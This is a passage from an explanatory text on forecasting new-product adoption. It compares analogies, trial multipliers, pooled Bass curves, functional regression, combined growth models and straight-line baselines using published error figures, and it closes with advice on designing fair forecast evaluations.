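| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4% |
| The most similar product | 64.9% |
| One product picked at random | 69.3% |

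All the methods that a forecaster could have used in practice had high errors. Averaging several analogies gave better forecasts than relying on the most similar product, which was not significantly better than a product picked at random. Averaging helped even when the analogies were chosen at random, but using more than five or six added little. Published averages of p and q for consumer electronics from two sources had errors of 69% and 103%, which were worse than the errors from using this data's own averages.

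Averaging stops helping because all the analogies share some errors. Averaging six analogies cuts the independent part of the error by 59%, and averaging 23 cuts it by 79%, but neither reduces the shared part. Here the newer products tended to have a higher q than the older ones, perhaps because prices fell faster or word of mouth spread online. The regression forecasts underestimated q by 0.26 on average. Recent analogies may therefore be better than old ones, even though their records are shorter.

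The errors would have been higher in practice, because Goodwin and colleagues took each new product's ceiling from its actual sales. A company would have had to estimate the ceiling too.

Analogies are more useful once a product has some sales of its own. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, forecast how many people would try a product in its first year. In 12 national launches, an average of 31% of the people who tried the product in its first year had done so by week 13, so Wright and Stern multiplied the week-13 count by about 3.2. Szabo and Huberman used the same method for online videos. Wright and Stern then applied their multiplier to 34 prescription drugs that they had not used to calculate it.

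| Forecast from 13 weeks of data | Average error over the remaining weeks | Error at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from earlier launches | 12% | 26% |
| Curve fitted to each drug | 20% | 28% |
| Straight line | 25% | 41% |

The 43% reduction in error that Wright and Stern report, compared with the fitted curve, is for the middle column. The reduction for the year-end total was only 8%. Still, a single number taken from other products did at least as well as a curve fitted separately to each drug.

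The multiplier has to come from comparable launches. In controlled test markets, where new products reach the shops immediately, 60% of the first year's triers had bought by week 13, so the multiplier from week 13 to the full year is about 1.7. A company that used this multiplier for a national launch would forecast only about half the actual number of first-year triers.

### Pooling unfinished histories

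A carmaker deciding how many spare parts to order in a final production run may have no complete demand history for a similar part. Goldsmith and Sachs therefore pooled incomplete histories. They divided each part's monthly demand by its total demand so far, fitted a single Bass curve to all 175 parts, and scaled that curve back up for each part. The records covered nine years, and the table shows the average error in forecasts of total demand over the remaining years.

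| Data used | Standard Bass model, each part alone | One curve for all parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 65% | 32% |
| 5 years | 53% | 25% |
| 6 years | 39% | 22% |

Pooling roughly halved the error even after four years, when demand for most parts had probably not yet peaked. The rough argument about noise in the section on Bass forecasts suggests why. A single product with a ceiling of 1,000 buyers needs about 100 of them before the slowdown in its sales stands out from random variation. If 50 identical products share their data, random variation is smaller relative to their combined sales, and about 27 buyers per product are enough.

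With four years of data, the pooled forecasts were still 28% too high on average, so most of their 32% error was overestimation. A manufacturer relying on them would have ordered too many parts.

Goldsmith and Sachs also chose only parts whose records showed growth, maturity and decline within the nine years. This made the parts more alike than those in a typical warehouse, and pooling works less well for products that differ. In a simulation that mixed five types of demand curve, pooling raised the error from 30% to at least 72% for products already past their peak, but cut it from 98% to 22% or less for products that peaked late. Goldsmith and Sachs concluded that a good pool contains products that peak at similar times, but a forecaster can only guess which products will do so before they peak.

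### Borrowing whole curve shapes

Pooling in this way assumes that every product follows a Bass curve. Sood, James and Tellis (2009), in *Functional Regression*, let past products determine the shape instead. An earlier version of the work, *Functional Data Analysis* (2007), used 760 curves showing the share of households that owned each of 21 products in 70 countries. The method first smooths each curve and describes it as

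curve = average curve + a₁ × (first shape) + a₂ × (second shape)

The score a₁ mainly reflects how high ownership climbs, and a₂ reflects whether growth comes early or late. Together, they captured over 99% of the variation in the smoothed curves over ten years. A regression uses the scores from a product's first years, along with similar scores for its speed of growth, to predict what comes next.

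The table shows errors in forecasting how many percentage points ownership would rise in a given year, using five years of data.

| Method | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other curves | 0.91 | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| Latest ownership level only | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Bass model | 0.30 | 1.24 | 1.95 |
| Regression on Bass parameters and product type | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
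| Curve shapes | 0.24 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Curve shapes and product type | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Adding the type of product, such as DVD player or dishwasher, cut the error of the curve-shape method by more than a third, but adding the region of the world made forecasts slightly worse. Five years ahead, the Bass model was no better than ignoring the product's own record and forecasting the average of other curves. With ten years of data, the ordinary Bass model gave the best forecast for the following year, but it was still slightly worse than that average five years ahead.

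These results probably overstate what a forecaster could achieve. Sood and colleagues held out curves at random rather than by date, so a forecast for DVD players in one country could draw on later sales of DVD players in another. They also excluded products that had not yet reached their fastest growth.

### Combining different models

Forecasters can also combine models of the same product. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, listed 29 growth models and sorted them into three classes according to when growth is fastest. In tests on simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model, and combined forecasts tended to beat those of the individual models.

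Combining forecasts from several models helps when some are too high and others too low. In an earlier example with 460,000 adopters at the sales peak, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves gave ceilings of 920,000, 1 million and 1.25 million, which average about 1,057,000. If the true ceiling is 1.1 million, the three curves miss by 143,000 on average, and the combined forecast misses by 43,000. If it is 1.5 million, all three are too low, and the combined forecast misses by 443,000, the same as their average miss. Combining S-curves therefore helps little when a market grows far beyond all their ceilings.

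### How good is a straight line?

In a 2018 doctoral thesis at Massey University, *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae compared forecasting methods on 25 technologies that were losing their markets to newer ones. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three observations was at least as accurate as the logistic, Bass, Gompertz and log-logistic curves. The average of all 25 declines, adjusted for their different speeds, was about as accurate as the best two of those curves.

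The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a straight-line forecast works there but fails once the curve flattens. Suppose a technology's market share follows a logistic decline from 73% to 62% to 50% over three years. A line fitted to those points forecasts 39% and 27% for the next two years, close to the curve's 38% and 27%. In the fourth forecast year, the line is at 4% and the curve at 12%, and by the fifth the line has fallen below zero.

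A line also does badly when growth is already slowing, as the year-end errors for the prescription drugs show. But it takes a minute to draw, so a forecaster should use a more complex model only if it predicts better.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model looks useful. In MacRae's study, the growth curves usually beat a forecast that repeated the last observed value, but that baseline is easy to beat when a technology is in rapid decline. On total error relative to the same baseline, none of the four curves beat the straight line on average.

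### Designing a fair test

Researchers have often tested these methods on very little data. Goodwin and colleagues describe one earlier test of analogies that used two later observations and another that used five. A better test starts with a list of every product launched in a given period, taken from records made at the time so that it includes products that later failed.

The researcher then fixes a date and makes every forecast using only data available by then. This restriction applies to base rates, analogies and ceilings as well as to the product's own sales. The researcher should also choose the baselines and the error measure before seeing any outcomes, to avoid the temptation to report whichever comparison favors the new method.

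Each forecast should come with an interval. Intervals rarely appear in research on new products, as Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) note in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*. Leaving failed products out of the evaluation can make intervals look much more reliable than they are. Suppose 80% intervals contain the outcomes for 80% of surviving products, but 30% of all launches fail and end up below their intervals. The intervals then contain the outcomes for only 56% of launches.

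Checking whether forecast intervals contain the stated share of outcomes takes a fairly large sample. With 50 independent products, accurate 80% intervals would usually contain between 34 and 46 of the outcomes, so even 35 would be weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow. Products launched in the same year face the same recessions and price wars, which makes their forecast errors similar. Fifty launches from one year provide less evidence than fifty spread over a decade, so the researcher should repeat the test from several starting dates.
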